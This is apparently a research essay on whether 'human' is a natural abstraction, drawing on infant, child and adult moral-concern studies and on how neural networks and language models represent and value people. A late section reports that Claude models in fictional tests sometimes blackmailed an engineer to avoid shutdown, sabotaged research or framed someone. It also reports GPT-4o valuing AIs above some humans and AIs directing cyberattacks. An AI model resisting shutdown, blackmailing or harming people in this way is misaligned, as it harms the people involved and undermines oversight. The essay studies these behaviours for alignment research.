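"Human" scores worst in training because it excludes the pets, toys and pictures that the detector responds to. "Has a face" scores perfectly, but it later includes the robot and the cartoon and leaves out a real person. Training measures only agreement with the detector, so a rule that shares the detector's mistakes scores better than one that avoids them. A real predictor would probably combine many features instead of choosing one rule, and might respond strongly to a smiling parent and weakly to a cartoon or a person seen from behind.

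Counting only the times the detector fires also favours broad rules. Every human is animate, so the rule "animate" can't miss more firings than "human" does, and the rule "anything at all" would miss none. To learn where a category ends, the predictor also needs examples where something is present but the detector doesn't fire.

### Why several cues might help

Byrnes's model has several detectors, and they make different mistakes. For example, a doll could trigger a face detector, and a radio could trigger a voice detector. Humans usually have both a face and a voice, as well as a typical way of walking. A predictor that has to account for all these cues might therefore learn what they have in common. This resembles the argument for natural latents, since "human" would explain why the cues so often occur together.

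Suppose the same baby also has a voice detector, and the predictor learns both from cases where a detector fires and from cases where it doesn't. The numbers are again invented, and the last three columns show how often each rule is wrong.

| Event | Times | Human | Animate | Has a face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The face detector fires, as before | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| The voice detector fires with no face in view (480 people, 20 radios) | 500 | 20 | 20 | 500 |
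| A pet walks past facing away, and neither detector fires | 300 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| A silent person faces away, and neither detector fires | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 1,850 | 170 | 410 | 500 |

"Human" now makes the fewest errors. The voices count against "has a face", and the pets that walk past count against "animate". But the result depends on the baby's surroundings. "Human" beats "animate" only if pets fail to trigger a detector more often than they trigger one, which here means more than 60 times. A baby who mostly saw its pets face-on would do better with "animate", and a baby with no pets would have no reason to prefer "human" over "animate" or the reverse.

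A more serious problem with the argument is that the rule "has a face or a human voice" would make no errors, because it describes exactly what the two detectors respond to. Adding more cues would lengthen the list without making it less accurate. The predictor would settle on "human" only if it favoured a single concept that the cortex had already formed, rather than a list of cues. Wentworth saw the same difficulty in training an AI on data about what people want.

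If one cue is missing, the others should still help. Some birds stop feeding a healthy chick if it lacks a single feature that normally prompts feeding. A human mother keeps caring for a baby that is silent or has its face covered, which suggests that she cares about the baby and not any one cue.

Extra cues are less useful against something that can produce several of them at once. A young cuckoo in a reed warbler's nest has a wide, bright mouth and a loud begging call, both of which evolved to prompt the warblers to feed it, and they keep feeding it even when it is much bigger than they are. The warblers may be responding to these cues without a learned concept of their young, so the case doesn't prove that a richer concept would fail in the same way. But it does show that cues can stop being independent when something benefits from imitating them. A doll designed to smile, talk and answer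 to its name would give a child several human cues at once, and more cues wouldn't necessarily help the child tell it from a person.

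## Whom human care picks out

If a crude detector trains the concept that guides our sympathy, some of the detector's mistakes may carry over into whom people care about. Human concern extends to some nonhumans and leaves out some humans. Children often value a dog as much as a person, adults can become attached to a cartoon, and both can be indifferent to other people.

### Helpers and hinderers

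The earliest evidence of concern comes from Hamlin's experiments with characters who help or hinder a climber on a hill. In the original study (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007), the characters were wooden shapes with eyes. Fourteen of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper instead of the hinderer, which suggested that babies' social feelings extend to anything with eyes and a goal.

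The ManyBabies 4 project repeated the hill experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues reported the results in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), using data from 567 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months. Of the infants who saw the climber, 49.3% chose the helper, about the rate expected by chance. In a comparison condition, where the shapes pushed a lifeless object up or down the hill, 55.9% chose the shape that had pushed it up, which was also not statistically different from chance.

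The original preference was therefore either a fluke or much weaker than the result of 26 babies out of 28 suggests. The new study used videos instead of a live show, which may have made the story harder for babies to follow. Babies might still favour helpers in other situations or at a later age. But Hamlin and Spelke disagree about why babies prefer the helper, and it is now doubtful that babies have that preference in this task. Better evidence about concern starts at around age five, when researchers can ask children whom they would help.

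### Children, dogs and pigs

In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks and Caviola (2021) told 207 American children aged five to nine that two boats were sinking and that nobody on board could swim. One boat carried people and the other carried dogs or pigs, in numbers from one to 100. The children could choose one boat to save or say they couldn't decide. Online, 222 adults answered the same questions.

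| Choice | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| One person or one dog | 35% person, 28% dog | 85% person, 8% dog |
| One person or one pig | 57% person, 18% pig | 93% person, 3% pig |
| One person or 100 dogs | 71% dogs | 61% person |

The researchers also gave each participant an overall score. Each choice was worth log₂(2x) points, where x was the larger number of beings in the dilemma, so saving one person over 100 dogs counted for more than saving one person over ten, but not ten times as much. Scores could range from −14.96, for someone who always saved the animals, to 14.96, for someone who always saved the humans. Children averaged 0.24 for dogs and 4.58 for pigs, while adults averaged 9.89 and 12.3. On average, the children put people ahead of pigs but not ahead of dogs.

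The children weren't just picking the bigger number. The results held when the researchers left out children who would save ten plates over one person, and children also differed from adults when each boat had one passenger. The children rated the intelligence and feelings of people, dogs and pigs much as adults did, so they didn't think more highly of animals' minds.

Children might have been reporting which animals they liked, so Wilks and Caviola asked another 61 children what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do. These children slightly prioritized people over dogs (1.74), but still far less than adults did (10.66).

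In the first study, children who regularly spent time with dogs leaned towards saving the dogs, with a score of −2.26, while other children scored 2.40. Contact with dogs may have widened their concern, or families that love animals may be more likely to have a dog. The difference was in the same direction in the smaller second study, but it wasn't statistically significant.

The people in the boats had no names or histories, so the dilemmas test fairly directly how much being human counts by itself. For many of these children, it counted for little. The dilemmas are a poor guide to how children treat people they know. Wilks and Caviola expect that many children would save their mother over any number of animals, and that some adults would save a puppy over ten serial killers.

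Paruzel-Czachura (2024) ran a similar test in Poland, where 170 children aged six to nine decided which way a toy train should go on a track with LEGO figures at each end. When the choice was between one person and one dog, 58% of children spared the person, compared with 83% of adults. The American children who made a choice split almost the same way, with 56% choosing the person. The share among all the American children was lower because 37% of them said they couldn't decide, whereas only one Polish child did.

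The Polish children and adults were more willing to sacrifice a chimpanzee than a dog. If concern simply grew with likeness to humans, they would have favoured the chimpanzee, which has hands and a flat face and is one of our closest relatives. People may care more about dogs because they live with them.

Paruzel-Czachura also asked whether a dog or a person should get a snack. Among children, 71% chose the dog and 16% chose the person; among adults, the figures were 61% and 29%. Most of these adults would spare a person over a dog, so their snack choice probably reflects who they thought needed feeding, not whose life mattered more.

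### Species or mind?

Humans differ from dogs in intelligence as well as species, so an adult who saves the person might be valuing either. Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, separated the two with a story about magical snow that had made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less so. The clever ones could speak, solve puzzles and plan ahead. All of them were equally able to feel pain and emotion. The researchers reused the sinking boats with 64 adults and 58 children in the United States and 91 adults and 94 children in Spain. The children were aged six to ten.

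In the table, −1 would mean that everyone saved the person and 1 that everyone saved the monkey.

| Choice | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever person or equally clever monkey | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Less clever person or clever monkey | −0.16 | 0.05 | −0.16 | 0.19 |
| Clever person or even cleverer monkey | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |

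Adults clearly favoured the person over an equally clever monkey, so species mattered to them in its own right. This attitude is often called speciesism, and children showed much less of it. The adults' preference almost disappeared when the monkey was cleverer than the person, and Spanish adults leaned slightly towards saving five clever monkeys over one clever person.

The clever monkey counts as a person but not as a member of *Homo sapiens*, and these adults seem to have given weight to both categories. Talking monkeys are hypothetical, though, and people might act differently if they met one.

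*Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reports that adults give humans more protection than animals even when the humans can't suffer and arguably have no interests left. A category based on species still includes a human who has lost all capacity for thought and feeling, while one based on minds would not.

How much people prioritize humans over animals also depends on the harm. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* found that adults distinguish humans from animals more sharply when judging killing than when judging torture. With animals, people seem to worry more about suffering than about death, so a single ranking of whose life to save leaves out part of what people care about.

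### When humans come first

Wilks and Caviola found no clear change between the ages of five and nine, which suggests that the strong adult priority for humans develops later. Bagus, Thiede and colleagues (2026), in *The association between eating behaviour and moral views on animals*, looked for the change among 571 Germans aged eight to 74. Participants said how far they agreed with statements such as "Animals are worth less than humans". Agreement rose fastest at around age 17, with a plausible range of 13 to 22. Nearly all of the rise was among people who ate meat.

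Bagus and colleagues suggest that teenagers bring their beliefs into line with what they eat. This would explain why acceptance of eating meat rose fastest earlier, at around 14. But the study compared people of different ages rather than following the same people as they grew up. Teenagers who care a lot about animals may also give up meat, which would make the remaining meat-eaters more speciesist on average even if nobody had changed their mind about animals.

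Other evidence points to an earlier change. *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which children showed how much they cared about various beings. Four-year-olds put more animals among those they cared about most, while ten-year-olds put more people there. *The developmental origins of moral concern* reports that total concern didn't change with age, and that older children were less willing to exclude anything altogether. So growing up may shift children's concern toward people more than it reduces it.

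Culture affects how far concern extends to other humans. Marshall and colleagues summarise a study in which children aged five to ten heard about a child who was hungry or had fallen over, and said whether a bystander had to help. In all five countries, the youngest children thought that parents, friends and strangers all had to help. In Germany and the United States, older children thought only parents had to. Older children in India and Japan generally kept the wider view, and in Uganda they were even more likely than younger ones to hold it. Comparable evidence about animals is scarce outside Western countries.

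Neldner (2026) questioned 1,025 children and adolescents aged four to 17, and 190 adults, about animals' minds. The participants came from 33 communities across 15 countries. They generally believed that animals think and feel, but in every society they denied that animals have humanlike thoughts. Children held this belief from an early age, and it stayed stable into adulthood. Children therefore seem to see humans as a distinct kind of thinker well before many of them treat humans as much more important.

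### Robots and toys

Robots can test the boundary of human care because they can act like people without being alive. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues introduced 90 children aged nine, 12 and 15 to Robovie, a humanoid robot. For 15 minutes the robot chatted with each child, played a guessing game and asked for a hug. An experimenter then interrupted the game and led Robovie to a closet, while the robot protested that this was unfair and that it was scared of the dark.

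In interviews afterwards, most children said that Robovie had feelings and could be a friend. They thought it deserved fair treatment and that people shouldn't harm it psychologically. But they thought that people could buy and sell it, and that it had no right to vote or to be paid for its work. The 15-year-olds granted it less than the younger children did, but more than half still thought it had a mind and some moral standing.

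A hidden operator controlled Robovie, so the children had met something more capable than the robots of the time. They had also just heard it plead for mercy. Ordinary owners may feel less concern for their robots. Kahn and colleagues describe an analysis of over 3,000 messages in online forums for owners of AIBO, a robot dog. Mental states were attributed to AIBO in 60% of the messages, but only 12% treated it as having moral standing.

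In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom compared a robot with both a human and a toy. They told 116 children aged four to 13, and 156 adults, about a character called Drew, whom a boy pushed over or called a mean name. Drew was a boy for some participants, a robot for others and a toy bear for the rest. The ratings below run from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot).

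| Question | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much did it hurt Drew? (children) | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| How much did it hurt Drew? (adults) | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| How much can Drew feel things such as fear and hunger? (children) | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| How much can Drew feel things such as fear and hunger? (adults) | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

Children thought the robot was hurt almost as much as the boy was. But they also gave the toy bear a high rating, and some may have been answering as if they were inside the story, so a child who says a teddy is hurt might still be happy to leave it out in the rain.

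The adults' views on punishment are another reason for caution. They thought someone who attacked the robot deserved only slightly less punishment than someone who attacked the boy, even though they said the robot was barely hurt. They may have been judging the attacker's character, so a wish to punish isn't good evidence of sympathy for the victim.

In further experiments, Reinecke and colleagues found that as children got older, they tended to deny that robots have feelings and gave robots less moral standing. Concern for animals seems to narrow differently. American adults valued people over dogs much more strongly than children did, although both groups had similar views of what dogs can feel. A more accurate concept of a robot could explain why concern for robots fades, but it doesn't explain why people come to value dogs less.

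### Learning to care about a cartoon

Adults can also come to care about something they know isn't real. Wachtel's *How the Brain Learns to Care* describes experiments that Yi Zhang, Leor Hackel and colleagues published in 2025. Participants watched a cartoon character go through everyday highs and lows, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bike. After each scene, a number on the screen showed whether the participant had gained or lost something. For some participants, the character's happy moments consistently came with gains.

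These participants later felt more empathy for the character in new scenes, even though the rewards had stopped. They also worked harder for rewards while watching the character be happy. In the last experiment, they chose gift cards for the character and sometimes lost points if they chose the one it would like. They were more likely than other participants to choose that card anyway, or hesitated longer before choosing a different one.

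The effect was subtle, and giving up points for a cartoon is a small sacrifice. But the training changed how people felt about the character, presumably without persuading anyone that it was alive, so what people care about can depend on their history of reward as well as on their concepts. The same process could strengthen care for real people, since in a family or a team one person's success often benefits the others.

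### Choosing whom to empathise with

People also have some control over whether they empathise. In *The Complex Ways Humans Empathize With Other Animals* (2022), Lucchesi describes a study by Daryl Cameron and colleagues in which participants preferred empathising with a human to empathising with a koala. The researchers then presented humans and koalas separately and let participants choose between empathising and staying objective. Most chose to stay objective about the humans, but they were not similarly reluctant to empathise with the koalas.

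Cameron suggests that people put their own species first when humans and animals compete. If so, the sinking boats and the toy train may make adults look less concerned about animals than they usually are, because every dilemma forces such a competition. The second result also shows that people can recognise someone as human and still prefer not to feel anything for them. Empathy with a person may seem more demanding, or more likely to create an obligation, than empathy with a koala.

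### Do people see their enemies as less than human?

Humans direct much of their worst behaviour at other humans. A common explanation is dehumanisation, the idea that people withhold concern from others because they see them as less than human. Propaganda that calls people rats or parasites seems to support it. According to a milder version, infrahumanisation theory, people credit their own group with more of the emotions that only humans have, such as hope and remorse, but still credit other groups with simple emotions that animals share, such as fear and anger.

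Earlier studies seemed to show more than dislike, because people also attributed unpleasant human emotions, such as guilt, more to their own group than to others. Enock, Tipper and Over (2021), in *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution*, noticed a flaw in this argument. Guilt is unpleasant to feel, but people think better of a wrongdoer who feels it. The earlier studies had left out human emotions that reflect badly on the person who feels them, such as schadenfreude, pleasure in someone else's misfortune.

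Enock and colleagues ran 13 experiments with 1,690 participants. The first six used the usual kinds of emotion and broadly reproduced the earlier findings, for groups including Muslims (as seen by Christians), criminals and people who opposed vaccination. The next six used the same groups but included both prosocial and antisocial emotions. Participants attributed fewer prosocial human emotions to the other group, but more antisocial ones. The same pattern appeared in a final experiment with groups that had no history of conflict or stereotypes.

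Dislike explains the results better than dehumanization does, because people who saw the other group as less human should have denied it both kinds of emotion. Brennan, Enock and Over reached a similar conclusion about punishment in *Attribution of Undesirable Character Traits, Rather Than Trait-Based Dehumanization, Predicts Punishment Decisions* (2024). The bad traits people saw in others predicted the harshness of punishment better than a supposed lack of human traits did.

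These findings count against the milder theories, but they don't rule out dehumanisation in a war or a genocide, which online questionnaires can't reproduce. Even there, the evidence is mixed. Enock and colleagues cite the philosopher Kate Manne and the psychologist Paul Bloom, who point out that propaganda often accuses its victims of things only a human could do. For example, Nazi propaganda called Jews treacherous and corrupt, accusations that don't apply to animals such as rats.

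The remedy for cruelty depends on whether the concept of "human" or the motive fails. If people were cruel because they hadn't recognised their victims as human, a better concept would make them kinder. But people who are cruel out of hatred or fear may already have an accurate concept, and it can even make the cruelty worse. For example, a guard who tries to humiliate a prisoner is counting on the prisoner to feel shame.

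Natural-abstraction optimism directly addresses only one of the failures of sympathy that Byrnes lists, the failure of the concept. Persuading someone that criminals feel hope and remorse might help if they had assumed otherwise, but it would do much less for someone who knows this and wants criminals to suffer anyway.

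## How artificial networks represent and treat humans

If two babies develop the same category, it may be because they inherited the same biases. Artificial neural networks are a more direct test of the natural abstraction hypothesis. A network starts with random settings, and training adjusts them until it does well at a task, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. It has no inborn face detector, so if it still develops the category "human", the category can't have come from evolution.

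But people decide what to photograph and which labels to use, and a network may just be copying those decisions. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that a network's size and design made almost no difference to how closely it matched people's judgements of which things are alike. The training data and the training task mattered much more. The networks represented some human concepts well, including food and animals, but not others, such as royalty or sport. The concepts a learner converges on therefore seem to depend on what it sees and what it has to do, as well as on how the world is divided up.

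### Do networks separate humans from animals?

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared people with VGG-16, a network trained to label photographs. They used 4.7 million answers from people asked to pick the odd one out of three objects. VGG-16 can't answer questions, so for each set of three pictures the researchers found the two that produced the most similar activity in the network and counted the third as its choice. They then worked out which properties, such as "food-related" or "round", would explain the choices, and found 68 for people and 70 for the network.

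Both lists included a property related to animals. The two versions looked the same in their best examples but covered different things. Mahner and colleagues found pictures of animals that scored high on the human version and very low on the network's. The network's version also gave high scores to some non-animals, including cages and mesh, perhaps because people often photograph animals behind bars. A system whose concern followed this property would miss some animals and care about some cages. VGG-16 may well hold better information about animals elsewhere.

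More recent models do better at grouping objects. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the odd-one-out task to GPT-3.5, which read descriptions of the objects, and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which saw pictures. They described each model's choices with 66 properties and tested whether these could sort objects into 18 categories. The properties put 83.4% of objects in the right category for GPT-3.5, 78.3% for Gemini and 87.1% for people, compared with about 10% for guessing. All three sets of properties included some related to animals. GPT-3.5 also had separate properties for wild animals and livestock, a distinction that depends on what people do with animals, not on biology.

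We can't tell from either study whether "human" separates from "animal". Both used pictures or descriptions from THINGS, a collection of 1,854 objects. When Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019, *THINGS*) chose the objects, they left out words for people in particular roles ("doctor"), of particular origins or in particular relationships ("father"). These rules still allowed a general word such as "woman", but they removed most of the ways a person could appear. Du's 18 categories include "animal" and "body part" but not "person". The results support a division between animate and inanimate things, much like the one O'Doherty and colleagues found when they compared infants' brains with AlexNet.

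Du and colleagues also found that the models' properties helped predict activity in areas of the human brain that respond to faces and bodies. That could mean the properties carry some information about people. However, they used another network, CLIP, to estimate the properties of the photographs that people saw in the scanner, so some of the match may come from CLIP.

### Predicting what animate things will do

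In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Treger and Ullman (2025) tested whether an early category helps a network learn. They adapted an experiment by the psychologist Amanda Woodward, in which infants saw someone reach for one of two objects. When the objects swapped places, the infants expected the person to reach for the same object in its new position.

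Treger and Ullman made sequences of simple icons in which an actor approached one of two objects and the objects then swapped places. Two networks had to predict whether the actor would go left or right. Animate actors always followed the object, and inanimate actors always returned to the same place. One network received a label marking each actor as animate or inanimate, with no explanation of what the label meant, while the other received no label.

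With 320 training examples, the network with labels reached perfect accuracy, while the other reached about 80%. Four times as many examples raised the second network's accuracy only to 87%. When tested on actors they had never seen, the network with labels was again perfect, and the other reached 65%.

Labels from an experimenter give a network a lot of help, so Treger and Ullman also had a network learn the distinction itself from whether the actor moved unaided. It learned the distinction quickly and then used it to make predictions, which supports the idea that a crude early category can make later learning easier. The network without labels had all the evidence it needed and still did poorly, which shows that a useful category isn't always easy to find.

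The animate actors included people, animals and hands, and they all behaved in the same way. Separating girls from dogs would not have improved the network's predictions, so its training did not favor forming a category of humans. Real people and dogs behave differently, but a learner benefits from distinguishing them only if its task depends on that difference.

In a later version of the paper, Treger and Ullman compared 200 adults with eight models that handle both images and text. Each adult watched one short video of either an animate actor, such as a girl or a dog, or an object pushed by a pendulum. They then chose which of two pictures was more likely to come next. The models answered the same questions about all 200 videos. The first two columns of figures show the percentage of correct answers; guessing would score 50%. The last column shows how many percentage points more often the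 adults and models expected a return to the same place for objects than for animate actors. A learner that treated the two alike would score about zero.

| | Animate | Inanimate | Difference in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75 | 81 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 88 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 90 | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 58 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 94 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 50 | 3 |
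| Qwen VL Max | 48 | 49 | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 60 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41 | 47 | −12 |

Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than chance on animate actors and better than people on objects. It mostly predicted a return to the same place for both, though more often for objects. GPT-5.2 tended to make the opposite prediction. The older models and Gemini 3.1 Flash hardly distinguished actors from objects, while the other four newer models clearly did.

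This is harder to interpret because the pendulum appeared only in the videos of objects, so a model could have responded to a visible push without classifying anything as animate or inanimate. The comparison also grouped the girl with the dog, so even a perfect score would not show whether a model had a category for humans.

### Learning "human" from text

Unlike infants, language models learn mainly by predicting text. They encounter the word "human" in anatomy textbooks, court rulings, novels and arguments about embryos or people in comas, and they don't need a face to activate the concept. Current models can easily explain that a sleeping person is human and a talking doll isn't, but no experiment has shown that babies understand this.

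Evidence also suggests that models learn the structure of human concepts from text, as well as individual facts. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that language models' representations converge on a shared structure, which predicts people's judgements and resembles patterns of human brain activity. But models lack some of the content of human concepts. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words. The models matched people on features that don't depend on the senses or movement, but not on features that do. In this respect, models are roughly the reverse of a newborn, who is drawn to faces but knows almost nothing else about people.

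Language models are good evidence that a machine can have a rich concept of humans, but poor evidence that a learner would reach the concept independently. They learn from text by people who already used the word "human" consistently and argued over the hard cases. The same doubt applies to children, who may need language from adults to form a full concept of a person.

Where an AI's concept of humans came from may not matter much to someone building the AI, as long as the AI has it. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says that training on human text produces something that understands human values "fairly innately". But a model can understand what people value and still give it little weight, so we also need to look at what models choose.

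### How models rank humans, animals and AIs

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), researchers tried to measure what 23 language models prefer by asking them to choose between pairs of written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then looked for a score, or utility, for each outcome that would explain a model's choices. These scores fitted the choices of larger models better. Larger models' scores were also more alike, which the researchers suspect is because the models learned from overlapping data.

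To compare lives, the researchers varied the number at stake and fitted a curve:

U(N) = a · ln N + b

Here N is the number of lives, b is the utility of a single life and a measures how much the number matters. Each group has its own curve. If two groups have the same a, one life in the first group is worth e^((b₁ − b₂)/a) lives in the second.

By this measure, GPT-4o treated one life in Japan as worth roughly ten in the United States. It also put its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. The researchers note that the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked outright.

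These ratios can make a slight preference look large. Suppose that b₁ is higher than b₂ by 0.5. If a is 1, one life in the first group is worth about 1.6 in the second. If a is 0.2, because the model's choices hardly depend on the number of lives, the ratio is about 12, although the gap between single lives is the same. A ratio of ten to one may therefore reflect how a model handles numbers as much as whom it favours. The choices were also hypothetical. In a separate test with open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60% of the time, so the scores only partly predicted even what the models wrote.

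GPT-4o presumably knew that Americans and Japanese people are equally human. If it ranked their lives differently, a better concept of "human" wouldn't have corrected the ranking.

*Speciesism in AI* (2025) reports that most of the models tested scored below the average person on a questionnaire that measures speciesism. The researchers tentatively suggest that, in dilemmas about whom to save, the models may have given more weight than people do to mental ability and less to species as such. If they are right, the models' priorities are based on something closer to "person" than to *Homo sapiens*.

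The models also often accepted or expanded on statements about pigs, cows and chickens that they almost always refused to repeat about cats, dogs or dolphins. A pig isn't obviously less able to suffer than a cat, so the difference most likely comes from how people write about animals they eat and animals they keep as pets. The American children in the sinking-boat study also put dogs ahead of pigs.

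Several other studies do not measure whether models favour AIs over people, although they seem to show that they do. In the experiments in *AI-AI Bias* (2024), language models chose between products, or between papers, on the basis of texts by humans or by other models. They mostly favoured texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers warn that this could lead to discrimination against humans in general, since people who write for themselves might lose out to those who use an AI. A model could cause this harm just by favouring a certain style. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a re-analysis of the data, found that models share a liking for model-written text but have no detectable extra preference for their own.

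In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) found that models also favour AI as a field. Changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%. A model can overrate careers in AI without caring about AIs. Of these studies, only *Utility Engineering* asked models to weigh the wellbeing of AIs against that of humans, and its result for GPT-4o is now old.

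### How far trained concern carries over

After a model has learned from text, developers train it further on examples of how it should act. These can cover only a small share of the situations it will meet, so its behaviour in the rest depends on what it has learned from the examples.

In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of it consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas in the tests the models could use tools and act by themselves. Both settings involved people to protect, and nothing suggests that the models failed to recognise the engineer as human, but their good behaviour depended partly on the setting.

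Kutasov and colleagues then compared several ways to fix the problem in Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the amount of training in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
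| Similar dilemmas, with answers that avoid the harmful act | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also give ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% or less |

Training on advice to users carried over to decisions about whether to blackmail someone, though the two tasks are quite different. It needed far less data than training on dilemmas like those in the test, which had mainly improved the model's results on that test. It also did more to reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader set of tests. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate rose to 19%.

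Documents about those principles helped too, even though they contained no examples of the test. Together with stories about AIs that behave well, they cut the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. So the model had partly learned how a character called Claude behaves, rather than how anyone should treat people.

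Learners can draw different lessons from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about the values they were supposed to have, then trained them identically on how to behave. The models ended up with different values. A child who learns from a crude face detector is in a similar position, because more than one rule fits the detector's firings.

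These methods haven't solved the problem. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey, who leads work at Anthropic on what happens inside models, wrote this seven months after Kutasov and colleagues. The two accounts are compatible, because training that carries over to one new kind of dilemma may still fail in others. Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AIs directed cyberattacks at real people and systems.

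### The missing test

None of these experiments shows whether a model's concern follows its own concept of a human. Kutasov and colleagues measured harmful acts, which a model could avoid by learning that blackmail is wrong, without learning who counts as a victim. The people in their scenarios were also ordinary adults, whom almost any concept of a human would include. The studies of preferences compared different kinds of being but didn't check which ones each model counted as human.

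A better test would measure a model's concept of humans and its concern for them in the same model. Researchers could first find out which unusual cases the model classes as human, such as a patient who will never wake up, a person who appears only as an account number in a log, or a chatbot that claims to be a person. They could then give the model a task that would harm one of them if completed, and see whether it holds back for the cases it classed as human. Changing only the classification would be even more informative. For example, a model might be about to delete an account that it takes for a bot's, and then read a line in a file showing that the account belongs to a person who depends on it. If the model's concern follows its concept, that line should change what it does, even if the person never writes anything.

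Researchers would have to look inside the model as well as ask it for its reasons. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, so the category that guides its actions may not appear in the text. *Utility Engineering* offers a starting point because it predicted a model's preferences from the model's internal activity. A similar method might find the model's category of humans and show whether the same activity affects what the model does when someone could get hurt.

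## What the gap does to the optimistic argument

Natural-abstraction optimism rests on four premises:

1. Capable learners converge on the abstractions that are most useful for prediction.
2. "Human" is one of those abstractions.
3. Infants attend to people from birth, which shows that "human" is easy to find.
4. When a learner picks up care from human examples, the care attaches to the concept "human".

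If all four claims are true, an AI that learns to care from people will care about actual people. The infant evidence mainly concerns the claim that "human" is easy to find, which is meant to support the claim that it is a natural abstraction. The argument doesn't need that support, because a concept can be natural and still hard to find. Oxygen, for example, is a useful abstraction for predicting what will burn, but chemists didn't discover it until the 1770s.

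Wentworth and Lorell rely on other evidence for the claim that learners converge. People understand one another's words, neural networks contain structure that people can interpret, and engineers have had some success in merging separately trained networks. They conclude that convergence is the default, at least to a large extent. Infant studies also provide little evidence about care, since the finding that infants prefer helpers failed to replicate.

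### How much should early attention count?

Bayes' rule shows how far an observation should change someone's confidence in a claim. Let H be the claim that "human" is a natural abstraction, and E the observation that newborns are drawn to faces. Then:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the observation would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. When the ratio is close to one, the observation should hardly change anyone's mind.

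Natural selection would have favoured a face detector in babies whether or not H is true, because a baby that looks towards its carer is more likely to get fed. Chicks and tortoises are also drawn to face-like patterns, though they have no use for the concept "human".

Suppose someone starts 60% confident in H. They think there is a 95% chance that newborns would be drawn to faces if H were true, and a 90% chance if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so learning that newborns are drawn to faces raises their confidence from 60% to 61%. The table applies the same method to other observations, each time starting from 60%. All the probabilities are invented.

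| Observation | Probability if H is true | Probability if H is false | Likelihood ratio | New confidence in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborns are drawn to faces | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 61% |
| Newborns don't prefer a human face to a matched monkey face | 85% | 90% | 0.94 | 59% |
| Toddlers group people apart from other animals | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 69% |
| A network with no face detector or labels learns a category that includes people seen from behind and excludes dolls | 80% | 20% | 4 | 86% |
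| The same network fails to learn that category | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 27% |

Newborns are interested in faces but don't prefer human ones, and neither finding matters much to the optimist's argument. The toddlers' category matters more, but toddlers have had 19 months of help from adults who already sort the world into people and animals. The last two rows show the possible results of an imaginary experiment, which would be far more informative because neither evolution nor a parent could have supplied the category.

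Evolution could not have built a face detector if faces had no regular layout, so the detector is evidence of real structure in the world. An optimist might object on these grounds that 90% is too high. But the structure is two eyes above a mouth, which macaques have too. Early attention may therefore be good evidence that "face" is a natural abstraction but very weak evidence that "human" is one.

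### Newborns are not capable learners

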